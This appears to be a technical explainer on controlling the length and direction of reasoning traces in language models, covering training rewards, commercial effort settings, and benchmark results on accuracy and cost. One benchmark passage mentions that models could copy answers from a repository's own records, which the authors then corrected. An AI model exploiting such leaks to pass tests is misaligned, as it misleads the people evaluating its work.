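# Controlling the length and direction of reasoning in frontier language models

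## What a reasoning trace is and where it can be controlled

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 made such models popular in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1 and a published training recipe. The trace takes time and money to generate and often affects whether the answer is right, so users and developers have reason to want control over its length and content. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally and defines a reasoning model purely by its output, as a model that produces an intermediate text working through a task step by step.

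### How a model produces a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the network takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. In a reasoning model, a special marker opens the trace. The model then generates working text until the sampled token is a second marker, which closes the trace. Everything after that is the answer. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the trace the same way and calls the answer the main response.

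After the marker that closes the reasoning trace, the same network continues predicting tokens with the whole trace in its context. Changing the trace can therefore improve or worsen the answer.

A model can put nearly all of the probability on one token. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) looked at the first token of the trace in two models with public weights, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. "Okay" received 99.89% of the probability in Qwen, out of a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and 99.52% in OLMo. The traces begin to differ only after about the second token.

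*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces have a fairly regular structure. They define the problem, break it down to reach an interim solution, and then reconsider that solution, often several times, before settling on a final answer. Words like "wait" and "alternatively" tend to mark where each reconsideration begins. Early reconsiderations often try a new way of setting up the problem, while later ones mostly re-examine a set-up the trace has already covered, which the paper calls rumination. Qwen3's traces are similar, but those of OpenAI's gpt-oss follow a very different pattern.

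OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The trace comes before the answer, but when a model uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor, it can also reason between tool calls, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*. A single response may therefore contain several stretches of reasoning.

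### Why training leaves the wording mostly free

DeepSeek's published recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model during training when an automatic check finds its answer correct. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, notes that the term "rule-based rewards" also appears in the literature.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model and gave it a template: reasoning inside one pair of tags, answer inside another. For each question the training program sampled 16 outputs. It then scored each one by rule. In mathematics it compared the final answer with a reference answer, and in programming it ran the code against test cases. A smaller check looked at whether the output used the tags. The program turned the scores r into an "advantage" for each output by comparing it with the rest of its group:

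A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs receive a reward of 1 and the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the correct outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable, while a penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy.

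That calculation doesn't measure how the trace reads. For example, a reward rule in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1.1 for an answer that is correct and well formatted, 1.0 for one that is only correct, 0.1 for one that is only well formatted, and 0 for one that is neither. A trace that ends in a correct, well-formatted answer gets 1.1 whether it is 200 tokens long or 20,000, and whether it stays in English or switches to Chinese halfway.

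The reward doesn't depend on the trace, but the update applies the advantage to the whole output, including the trace. If a correct output contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more probable too. The trace therefore changes a great deal during training, though nobody specifies how. Raschka's description of the trace as ignored during training is right about the reward but a little misleading about the update.

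This was visible in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by this method alone. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer although DeepSeek did not reward length. The only limit on length was 32,768 tokens. When DeepSeek raised it to 65,536 partway through training, length and accuracy both jumped. The traces were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

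The trace is only "mostly free" because developers do control some aspects of it. For the full DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. A separate safety reward covered the entire response, including the trace, while the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary. The trace's style came largely from early traces that annotators and another model had rewritten into a conversational first person. The trained model then used "I" more often, whereas R1-Zero had tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek-AI cautions that this vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

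There is some evidence that the lack of supervision makes traces harder to control afterwards. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that when a small OLMo model was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, the share of its traces that followed instructions about their wording fell by more than a factor of ten. This is consistent with the idea that models lose abilities that training doesn't reward, though OpenAI says it does not yet understand why such control is low. The lack of supervision at OpenAI is partly deliberate, since the company has committed not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models.

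### Length, form and direction

Controlling a trace can mean controlling its length, form or direction. Length is the number of tokens. Form covers the language, format and structure of the text. Direction covers which steps the model takes, what it considers and when it backtracks.

Anthropic's guide includes a short worked example that finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 using Euclid's algorithm (divide, keep the remainder, repeat). The first row below follows that working, and each of the other rows is an invented variant that changes one property.

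| What changes | Reasoning trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1071 is 2 × 462 plus 147. Then 462 is 3 × 147 plus 21. Then 147 is 7 × 21 with nothing left over. So the divisor is 21. | 21 |
| Length | Remainders 147, 21, 0. So 21. | 21 |
| Form | 1071 es 2 × 462 más 147. Luego 462 es 3 × 147 más 21. Luego 147 es 7 × 21 y no sobra nada. El divisor es 21. | 21 |
| Direction | Factorise both. 1071 is 3 × 3 × 7 × 17. 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. They share 3 and 7, so the divisor is 21. | 21 |

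The short version uses fewer tokens and the Spanish version uses another language, but both take the same steps. Only the last row shows a different method of solving the problem.

In practice, controls on length, direction and form overlap. Asking for a longer trace often adds an extra check (1071 / 21 = 51, 462 / 21 = 22, no common factor left), which also changes the direction. Banning the word "wait" changes the form, but if the word usually introduces a second look, the ban may remove that too. Controlling form probably takes more than one ability. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models and found that those better at adding markers to a trace or changing its style were, if anything, slightly worse at leaving things out of it.

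### Where control can act, and who has access

There are four places to intervene:

- the request, where a user picks an effort setting (a named level such as low or high) or writes an instruction about the trace;
- the decoding process, where a program overrides the choice of the next token, for instance by closing the trace early or inserting text;
- the training, where a developer changes the rewards or the examples;
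- the internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each token, to which a researcher can add a steering vector.

How well a limit on reasoning length works depends on where it is applied. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 struggles to keep to a token budget stated in the prompt, but that enforcing a budget reduced costs considerably with little loss of performance.

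Anyone who has a model's weights and the hardware to run it can use all four. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public and it shows its traces in full, which is why so much of the research concerns it and other models with public weights. The developer of a closed model can also use all four on its own system. Its customers have far less control, and often cannot read the traces they are trying to control.

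OpenAI does not return raw reasoning tokens through its application programming interface (API), but developers can request a summary. Google also provides summaries for its Gemini models, though its thinking levels and budgets apply to the raw thoughts, not the summaries. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary. Its newer models omit the summary by default, and no display setting returns the raw reasoning.

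Providers restrict editing of the reasoning as much as reading it. When the summary is omitted, Anthropic's API returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer sends back in later turns, and ignores any text the customer writes into the empty field. OpenAI also keeps its reasoning items opaque, and from GPT-6.2 onwards it drops them if the preceding conversation has been edited. It describes this as a safeguard against distillation, which means training a rival model on its model's outputs.

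Users of a closed model can control its reasoning only through the request and a hard cap on total output, which is a crude form of decoding control. Hidden traces also limit what outsiders can verify. They can count tokens, because the bill lists them, but a summary in English doesn't prove that the trace was in English. Kwon and colleagues left the Claude models and OpenAI's o-series out of their tests because, as of October 2025, the APIs did not supply the traces. Some APIs give partial access. Van Deventer and colleagues could score the traces of GLM-5.2, but its API gave them no token probabilities and no way to ban a token. They tried to imitate a ban by discarding samples that began with the wrong word, but gave up because this was far too inefficient.

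### Compliance, accuracy and cost

Three measurements are enough to compare most methods. The first is the compliance rate, the share of outputs that satisfy an instruction. Kwon and colleagues write it as

compliance = (1/n) × Σ g(instruction_i, output_i)

where g is 1 if a checking program finds that output i followed its instruction and 0 if not. They compute it separately for the trace and for the answer, and the two can lie very far apart. Told to write its answer in JSON, a structured data format, gpt-oss-120b did so 75% of the time. Told to write its trace in JSON, it never did.

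Compliance figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score a model would get if it ignored the instruction. Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that 20% of a model's ordinary traces would already fall below it, so a model that ignores the limit scores about 20%. A model that ignores an instruction to write in capitals scores about zero, which makes an average over both kinds of instruction hard to interpret. Scoring rules also differ. Van Deventer and colleagues give partial credit between zero and one, so their averages are not directly comparable with a pass-or-fail rate.

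Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference. Cost depends mainly on the number of tokens generated, and users pay for all of them, including those they never see. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning rather than the summary, so the billed token count will not match the visible text. Waiting time usually rises with the token count.

A method that raises compliance by giving up accuracy has not controlled the reasoning in any useful sense, because the purpose of a trace is to improve the answers. A cap of 300 tokens guarantees compliance with a 300-token limit, but OpenAI warns that a response can hit its cap before any visible text appears, in which case the customer pays for the input and the reasoning and gets no answer. Similarly, a model could follow an instruction to reason in capitals by filling the trace with capitalised padding and then guessing. If accuracy falls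 to where it would be without a trace, the user could have switched the reasoning off and saved the money.

The opposite failure is more common with written instructions. Kwon and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words. Its trace used up the limit restating the request, and the model then correctly answered 15.

Whether a small loss in performance is acceptable depends on what the control is for. The language reward in DeepSeek-R1 slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people prefer a trace they can read. That seems a reasonable trade if a product displays its traces, but a poor one if nobody reads them. Length controls are harder to judge this way because any shortening of the trace may reduce accuracy. When Marjanović and colleagues tried training a model to respect token budgets, they saw signs of a trade-off between keeping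 to the budget and answering correctly. A fair test of a length method is therefore whether the model is more accurate with it than when a program cuts the model off at the same number of tokens and makes it answer.

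## Effort settings and token budgets in commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers control how much a model reasons by choosing a named effort level, such as low, medium or high. Anthropic and Google used to have customers set a number of tokens instead, but Anthropic's newer models reject that setting, and Google switched to levels with Gemini 3. A higher level tends to produce longer reasoning but doesn't set an exact amount, and the same level can mean different amounts on different models.

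### From token budgets to adaptive thinking

Anthropic's older control was a fixed token budget. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the customer set a budget of at least 1,024 tokens, normally below the cap on total output, and the model reasoned on every request. Anthropic suggested starting near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones.

The token budget was a target, not a strict cap. The API put it in the prompt as text, and the model could stop well before using it up.

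A fixed budget is awkward when requests vary in difficulty. If a company gives its support chatbot a budget of 10,000 tokens, a question about opening hours gets the same target as a dispute over three overlapping invoices. The model reasons about both, although it may finish the easy question early.

Anthropic phased out fixed token budgets in stages. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted both a budget, which set the depth of reasoning, and an effort level, which shaped the whole response. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 added adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each request whether and how long to reason, using the effort level as guidance. Those two models still accept a fixed budget, but Anthropic has deprecated the option. From the 4.7 models onwards, a request with a fixed budget returns an error.

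AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, written for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, claims that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget. This is weak evidence, because AWS sells the service and the document gives no figures.

With adaptive thinking, a model may answer an easy question without a reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that in tasks that involve tools, most of the reasoning usually happens in the first request after a user's message. Later requests that only process a tool's results may skip reasoning, even at the highest effort levels. Reasoning per request also tends to shrink as a conversation gets longer.

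Google made a similar change, from token budgets in Gemini 2.5 to levels in Gemini 3. In Google's sample code for Gemini 2.5, a budget of 0 turned reasoning off and −1 left the amount to the model. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, which documents a tool that passes these settings to several providers, says a positive number set a budget of up to 24,576 tokens on Flash and 32,768 on Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the newer levels as relative allowances, not strict token guarantees.

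OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini used named effort levels of "low", "medium" and "high", and the company later added levels at both ends of the scale. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 introduced "none", and every model after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supports "xhigh". GPT-5.6 added "max".

Some numeric limits remain. Docker also documents a task budget for Claude Opus 4.7, with 128,000 tokens as its example. The budget covers the reasoning, tool calls and answers in a whole multi-step task, so it limits the total tokens used without setting how much the model reasons at any one step.

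### What customers can set now

The table lists the levels for six models. The OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and its reasoning guide, and the Google rows come from Google's *Gemini thinking*. The Claude rows come mainly from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

| Model | Levels | Default | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes ("none") |
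| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | minimal, low, medium, high | medium | No "off" level |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium | No "off" level |

Several of the newest models no longer let customers turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol all reject the effort setting "none", although the cheaper GPT-6 Luna and the older GPT-6 Sol accept it. OpenAI tells customers who relied on "none" to use "low" instead. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a customer tries to disable thinking or set a fixed thinking budget. Google's lowest level for Gemini 4 Argon is "low". Some other Gemini models offer "minimal", but Google warns that this doesn't guarantee that reasoning is off.

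Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the specification of a model released in June 2026, lists thinking as "Adaptive (always on)". This label can mislead, because "always on" means only that the customer can't disable the mode. The model can still skip reasoning on a particular request.

Customers who can't switch reasoning off might ask the model not to reason, but this has become less dependable. Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, that instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, and it doesn't reliably reduce reasoning on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic advises customers to delete such instructions and lower the effort level. If a request relied on such an instruction to fit under a small output cap, the model may now use all the allowed tokens on reasoning and return no answer.

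### What a level changes besides the trace

On Claude, the effort level applies to every token in the response. Anthropic's *Effort* lists reasoning, explanations around the answer, and tool calls with their arguments. The level therefore affects the response even without reasoning.

Raising the effort setting can change Claude's working style as well as lengthen its trace. When fixing a failing test at low effort, for example, Claude tends to combine operations into fewer tool calls, start without announcing a plan and finish with a terse confirmation. At high effort, it may read more files, explain the plan first, summarise the changes in detail and write fuller code comments.

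Effort settings can have large side effects. Anthropic observed that in a coding product, at levels such as xhigh and max, Fable 5.2 started subagents (further model instances that each work on part of a job) to review its own work. Fable 5.1 didn't do this on the same tasks. Anthropic warns that subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost, and the length of the main trace doesn't reflect any of that cost. At low effort levels, Claude Opus 4.7 does little beyond what the user asked for.

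OpenAI has separate settings for reasoning and reply length. The effort setting guides how much the model thinks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* introduced a verbosity setting, with the values low, medium and high, that makes the reply more or less expansive. A customer can therefore ask for long reasoning and a two-line answer. GPT-5.6 added a "pro" mode, which does more model work before returning a single answer. OpenAI treats mode and effort as independent, so a customer can use pro mode at low effort.

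If a Claude model does better at high effort than at low, the improvement may come from the extra reasoning, the extra tool calls, or both, and an experiment that varies only the effort setting can't separate them.

### Soft levels and hard caps

Anthropic calls effort a behavioural signal and not a strict token budget. Its guide has become more cautious about when Claude thinks. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude "always thinks" at xhigh and "almost always" at high. By October it wrote that Claude thinks at high only "on most requests that benefit from it", and that no level guarantees reasoning on every request. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, in a version that covers the newer Claude models, still lists high as a level at which Claude always thinks. Developers who read only the AWS page could easily build software that relies on a reasoning trace in every response.

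The only firm limit is the cap on total output, which covers reasoning and answer together. Google says its infrastructure cuts output off at this cap without changing how the model allocates its thinking. A Gemini model at high effort with a cap of 2,000 tokens therefore reasons as it would with a larger cap until the system stops it at token 2,000. Google recommends lowering the effort level instead of the cap to save money without cutting answers off. OpenAI suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying its models.

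In a task with tools, Anthropic applies the token cap to each request separately. If an agent makes ten requests with a cap of 16,000 tokens each, the task can generate up to 160,000 tokens.

### Why equal names don't mean equal settings

Default effort settings differ between models, so switching models can change how much reasoning a developer gets. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to none, so a developer who changed only the model name would have switched reasoning off. Moving from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 raises the default from medium to high. Neither change produces an error, and the customer sees the difference only in results, waiting time and cost. Fable 5.2 also costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, which raises the bill further. Tinfoil, which hosts open models, lists max as the default for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

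Setting the effort level explicitly solves that problem but doesn't make two models comparable. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium. OpenAI advises customers moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to test their current level and the one below it, since GPT-5.6 can often match GPT-5.5's quality with fewer tokens.

In an independent test, *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models on 210 data-analysis tasks, most of them at several effort levels. Going from high to extra-high raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score by 4.0 points out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 11.5. Scores don't measure how much reasoning each level added, and each model ran each task only once per setting. Still, the same step had different effects on two models from one company. The paper's main comparison uses the highest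 level tested for each model, which is extra-high where the model has it. Gemini 3.8 Flash only goes up to high, so the models aren't all compared at the same level.

Software that sits between the customer and the model can change a level's meaning again. Docker's tool converts names into token budgets for models that need a number, such as older Claude models on Amazon's cloud:

| Level | Token budget |
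|---|---|
| minimal | 1,024 |
| low | 2,048 |
| medium | 8,192 |
| high | 16,384 |
| xhigh and max | 32,768 |

Docker's medium budget is four times its low budget, high is twice medium, and xhigh and max are the same. Docker chose these ratios, and they don't describe what the levels do on newer Claude models, where the levels have no published numbers. On those models, Docker's tool treats "minimal" as "low". On OpenAI's o-series, the tool's "none" only leaves the setting out of the request, so the model reasons at its default level. For models on the customer's own computer, the tool passes the budget to the program that runs the model. Docker notes that two such programs, MLX and SGLang, silently ignore it.

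Some options in product menus change how many models work on a task rather than adding a level of effort, and each model may reason no longer than before. According to Raschka, the "Ultra" option for GPT-5.6 uses about the same effort as max but spreads the work over four subagents. The effort menu in Anthropic's coding tool includes "ultracode", which combines xhigh with permission to launch several agents.

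Effort level names are therefore a poor way to compare models. The number of reasoning tokens billed is a better measure because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report it.

### How a model can learn several effort levels

The effort level reaches the model as text. Anthropic indirectly confirms this in its explanation of prompt caching, which gives a discount on text the provider has already processed. The API writes the effort value into the prompt, so changing it partway through a conversation can invalidate the cache. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low meant caching all 3,546 tokens again. OpenAI and Anthropic now both let developers change effort from a later point in the conversation without altering the earlier text, which preserves the discount on it.

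A word in the prompt affects the length of a model's reasoning only if the model has learned to connect the two. The developer guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain how to choose an effort level but not how the companies trained their models to respond to one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, suggests one way to train this response. The steps and numbers here are invented for illustration, and any of the three companies may use a different method.

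1. The developer has a model solve many problems several times each and keeps correct solutions of different lengths.
2. It puts "effort: low" in the prompt for the short solutions and "effort: high" in the prompt for the long ones. Answers with an empty trace can serve as examples for "none".
3. It trains the model to predict these solutions. After "effort: low", the marker that closes the trace becomes more probable early on.
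4. It continues with reinforcement learning, using a different reward for each label.

The last step could use the reward

r = c − λ × (tokens / 1,000)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the price of a thousand tokens. Suppose λ is 0.1 at low effort and 0 at high effort, and the model produces four outputs for one problem. The advantages below come from the same formula that DeepSeek used.

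| Output | Reward at low | Advantage at low | Reward at high | Advantage at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.95 | +1.27 | 1 | +1 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.60 | +0.61 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.40 | −1.27 | 0 | −1 |

At low effort, training reinforces the short correct output about twice as strongly as the long one. At high effort, it reinforces both equally, so length grows wherever longer traces are more often correct. The same network learns both behaviors, and the effort label determines which one it follows.

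The model can solve some harder problems only with a long trace. On such a problem at low effort, a correct output of 4,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.60 and a wrong guess of 500 tokens gets −0.05, so training still favours the long trace. This would produce the behaviour Anthropic describes, in which Claude at lower effort still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level. However, a correct answer that takes more than 10,500 tokens gets a lower reward than the quick wrong guess, so training at low effort would teach the model to guess instead of working through the problem.

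In this scheme, λ sets the penalty on length, and the reward includes no target length. A model trained this way would learn a general tendency for each effort level rather than a specific token limit, which would explain why a provider can promise relative allowances but not token counts. Training a model to keep to a stated number of tokens requires a reward that compares the length of the trace with that number.

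## What higher effort changes in results, cost and behaviour

Raising the effort level usually improves a model's average score and almost always raises the cost, but it doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular task. Customers can rarely measure the difference themselves, because when a task succeeds at high effort, they can't tell whether low effort would have been enough. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compare effort to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the buyer can't judge even afterwards how much of the service was necessary.

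Sun and colleagues ran eight models on the same tasks at several effort levels to find out what customers get for their money. Four of the models are closed (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5), and four have public weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). Two of the four benchmarks need only a single reply. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, which each model attempted ten times per level, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which each model attempted four times per level. In the other two, the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results over many calls. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro asks models to fix problems in real software. Sun and colleagues used 44 of the SWE-Bench Pro problems. They could afford only one run of each agentic task per level,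 and they left out the max level on the closed models because of its price.

### Average scores

The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in percent. SWE-Bench Pro appears twice because Sun and colleagues also built a corrected version, in which the model can't copy the answer from the software's own records.

| Benchmark | none | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
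| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

In mathematics, Sol gets nearly all of its improvement from having any reasoning at all, and effort levels above low add only three points. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna gains more from the higher levels, rising from 75.7% at low to 96.7% at xhigh. The agentic scores are much less certain, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±8 points on Terminal-Bench and ±14 on SWE-Bench Pro. Models can also score lower at low effort than with reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 5 got 79.7% on AIME with reasoning off and 72.3% at low, and Inkling got its best Terminal-Bench score with reasoning off, though the intervals overlap in both cases.

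Argo-Bench, a set of 210 data-analysis tasks, shows the effect of effort on long agentic work more clearly. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that every step up in effort helped the GPT-6 and Claude models. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points out of 100 from low to medium, 5.9 from medium to high, and a smaller amount at extra-high. Other models stopped improving sooner. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 8.6 points from low to medium, with no detectable gain after that, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 changed by less than 2 points beyond medium.

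Extra effort does little for a model that has misunderstood the task. In one group of Argo-Bench tasks, the model must decide where a food-delivery company should cut $9.6 million from its courier bonuses. At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra produced a careful statistical plan to cut the bonuses that bought the fewest courier-hours. But the company pays these bonuses to avoid surge pay, so the plan would have lost $86,281, and it scored 0. When the prompt included the purpose of the bonuses and the fact that the data had a control group, the average score across all models and effort levels rose from 18.5 to 61.7. By comparison, raising effort from low to extra-high increased Opus 5.5's score on the whole benchmark by 26.9 points.

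Higher effort has little room to improve results on short tasks that models already do well. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 models on choosing the right dictionary sense for a word in a sentence. GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored highest, with 95.6%, but the best Claude and Gemini models were within a point and statistically indistinguishable from it. Many of the hardest items depend on distinctions so fine that three professional lexicographers often disagreed about them, and more reasoning seems unlikely to settle those.

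Some scores fall at higher effort. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information. The model must find out what is true and then repair the situation. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
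| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The standard errors are up to 1.8 points, so the dips for Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash at high effort could easily be chance, but the much larger drop for Gemini 3.5 Flash is unlikely to be. At high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash hit the benchmark's 20-step limit on 89.2% of tasks, and its cost per solved task was $39.54, up from about $6.75 at low effort.

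Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to loops of internal thinking that crowded out useful actions. This explanation is incomplete, because the limit counts steps, not tokens, and a long trace before a single action uses only one step. The repetitive tool calls they also report explain the collapse more directly. The limit itself can also have a large effect on results. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of the tasks with a limit of 20 steps and 29.2% with a limit of 40.

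A second case, *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), doesn't involve tools. Models see a series of images from inside a simulated physical apparatus and have to identify which outside controls produced the changes. An answer counts only if all six steps are right. On 200 such questions, GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce.

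Lin and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that longer reasoning can bring in more details of the images without ensuring that the model reads them correctly, and that the misreadings then cause errors in later steps. They also used the same initial output limit at both effort levels and made a further call when an answer needed completing, so high-effort reasoning may sometimes have reached the limit.

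All the clear declines here are in Gemini Flash models, but the task matters too. At higher effort settings, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost accuracy on CaveBench but gained it on Argo-Bench, at least up to medium.

### Tasks that a model solves at low effort and fails at high

An average can rise while a model fails on tasks it used to solve. Sun and colleagues tested for this by comparing the sets of solved tasks. If S_low is the set a model solves at low effort and S_high the set it solves at high effort, extra effort only ever adds solutions when

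S_low ⊆ S_high

which means that every task in the first set is also in the second. The change in the total is the number of tasks gained minus the number lost, so a benchmark score alone can't show whether the condition holds.

It often doesn't. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at their highest level on at least one task that they had solved at their lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's step from high to xhigh is the clearest example because the total fell as well. Sol had solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high. At xhigh it failed on eight of those and solved five new ones:

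76 − 8 + 5 = 73

These losses don't show that extra reasoning made the eight tasks harder for Sol, because models sample their tokens at random and two runs at the same level can also end differently. Suppose that, at either level, Sol always solves 63 of the tasks and has an even chance of solving each of the other 26. On average, it would solve 76 tasks per run, and between two runs it would lose 6.5 and gain 6.5. That makes 13 changes, which is the number Sun and colleagues observed. If each change was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

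Sun and colleagues recognise the problem and checked it using repeated runs from the published results of DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks that five of their models had attempted four times at each level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh, which took it from 90 solved to 85. However, the losses were about as frequent as chance would produce. Sun and colleagues therefore call them observed reversals and don't claim that higher effort lowers the probability of solving any given task.

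The single-reply benchmarks have a similar weakness. When Inkling's effort was raised from low to medium on GPQA, it solved 21 questions it had failed at low effort and failed 5 it had solved. A question counts as solved if any of the four attempts is right. Each question has four options, so random guessing would solve 68% of them, and Inkling may have solved some of those five at low effort by luck.

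A customer who pays for a single xhigh run may see it fail on a task where a low-effort run would have succeeded. A second low-effort run could also fail where the first succeeded. The reversals are therefore good evidence that agents are unreliable from run to run, but little evidence that high effort is harmful.

### What the extra effort costs

The cost results are more reliable. To measure waste, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so higher effort can't have improved the outcome. On Terminal-Bench, moving from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost of such a task by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. In the most extreme case across all models and benchmarks, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. In the repeated runs on DeepSWE, average cost also rose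 at every step for all five models.

Longer reasoning accounts for only part of the increase. An agent usually sends the whole history of its work back to the model at each call, and the customer pays for that input every time. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history, n calls reread

1,000 × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens in total. That comes to 105,000 tokens for 15 calls and 378,000 for 28 calls, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the rereading. Sol's runs on SWE-Bench Pro follow this closely. The average number of calls went from 14.7 at low to 28.4 at xhigh, and input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60. On DeepSWE, input made up 69% to 91% of the cost at every level, and reasoning tokens made up at most 15%.

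This is also why switching reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it needed an average of 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 at "none", apparently because it couldn't plan within a call and took smaller steps instead. The reasoning charge disappeared, but the input charge rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task, and the total was 4.6 times the cost at low effort. A customer who turns off reasoning to save money on an agent should compare total costs first. This problem doesn't arise with a single question, because there is no history to reread.

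Users also spend time waiting. Sun and colleagues estimated a full cost for each task:

full cost = API charge + wage × (output tokens / tokens per second) / 3,600

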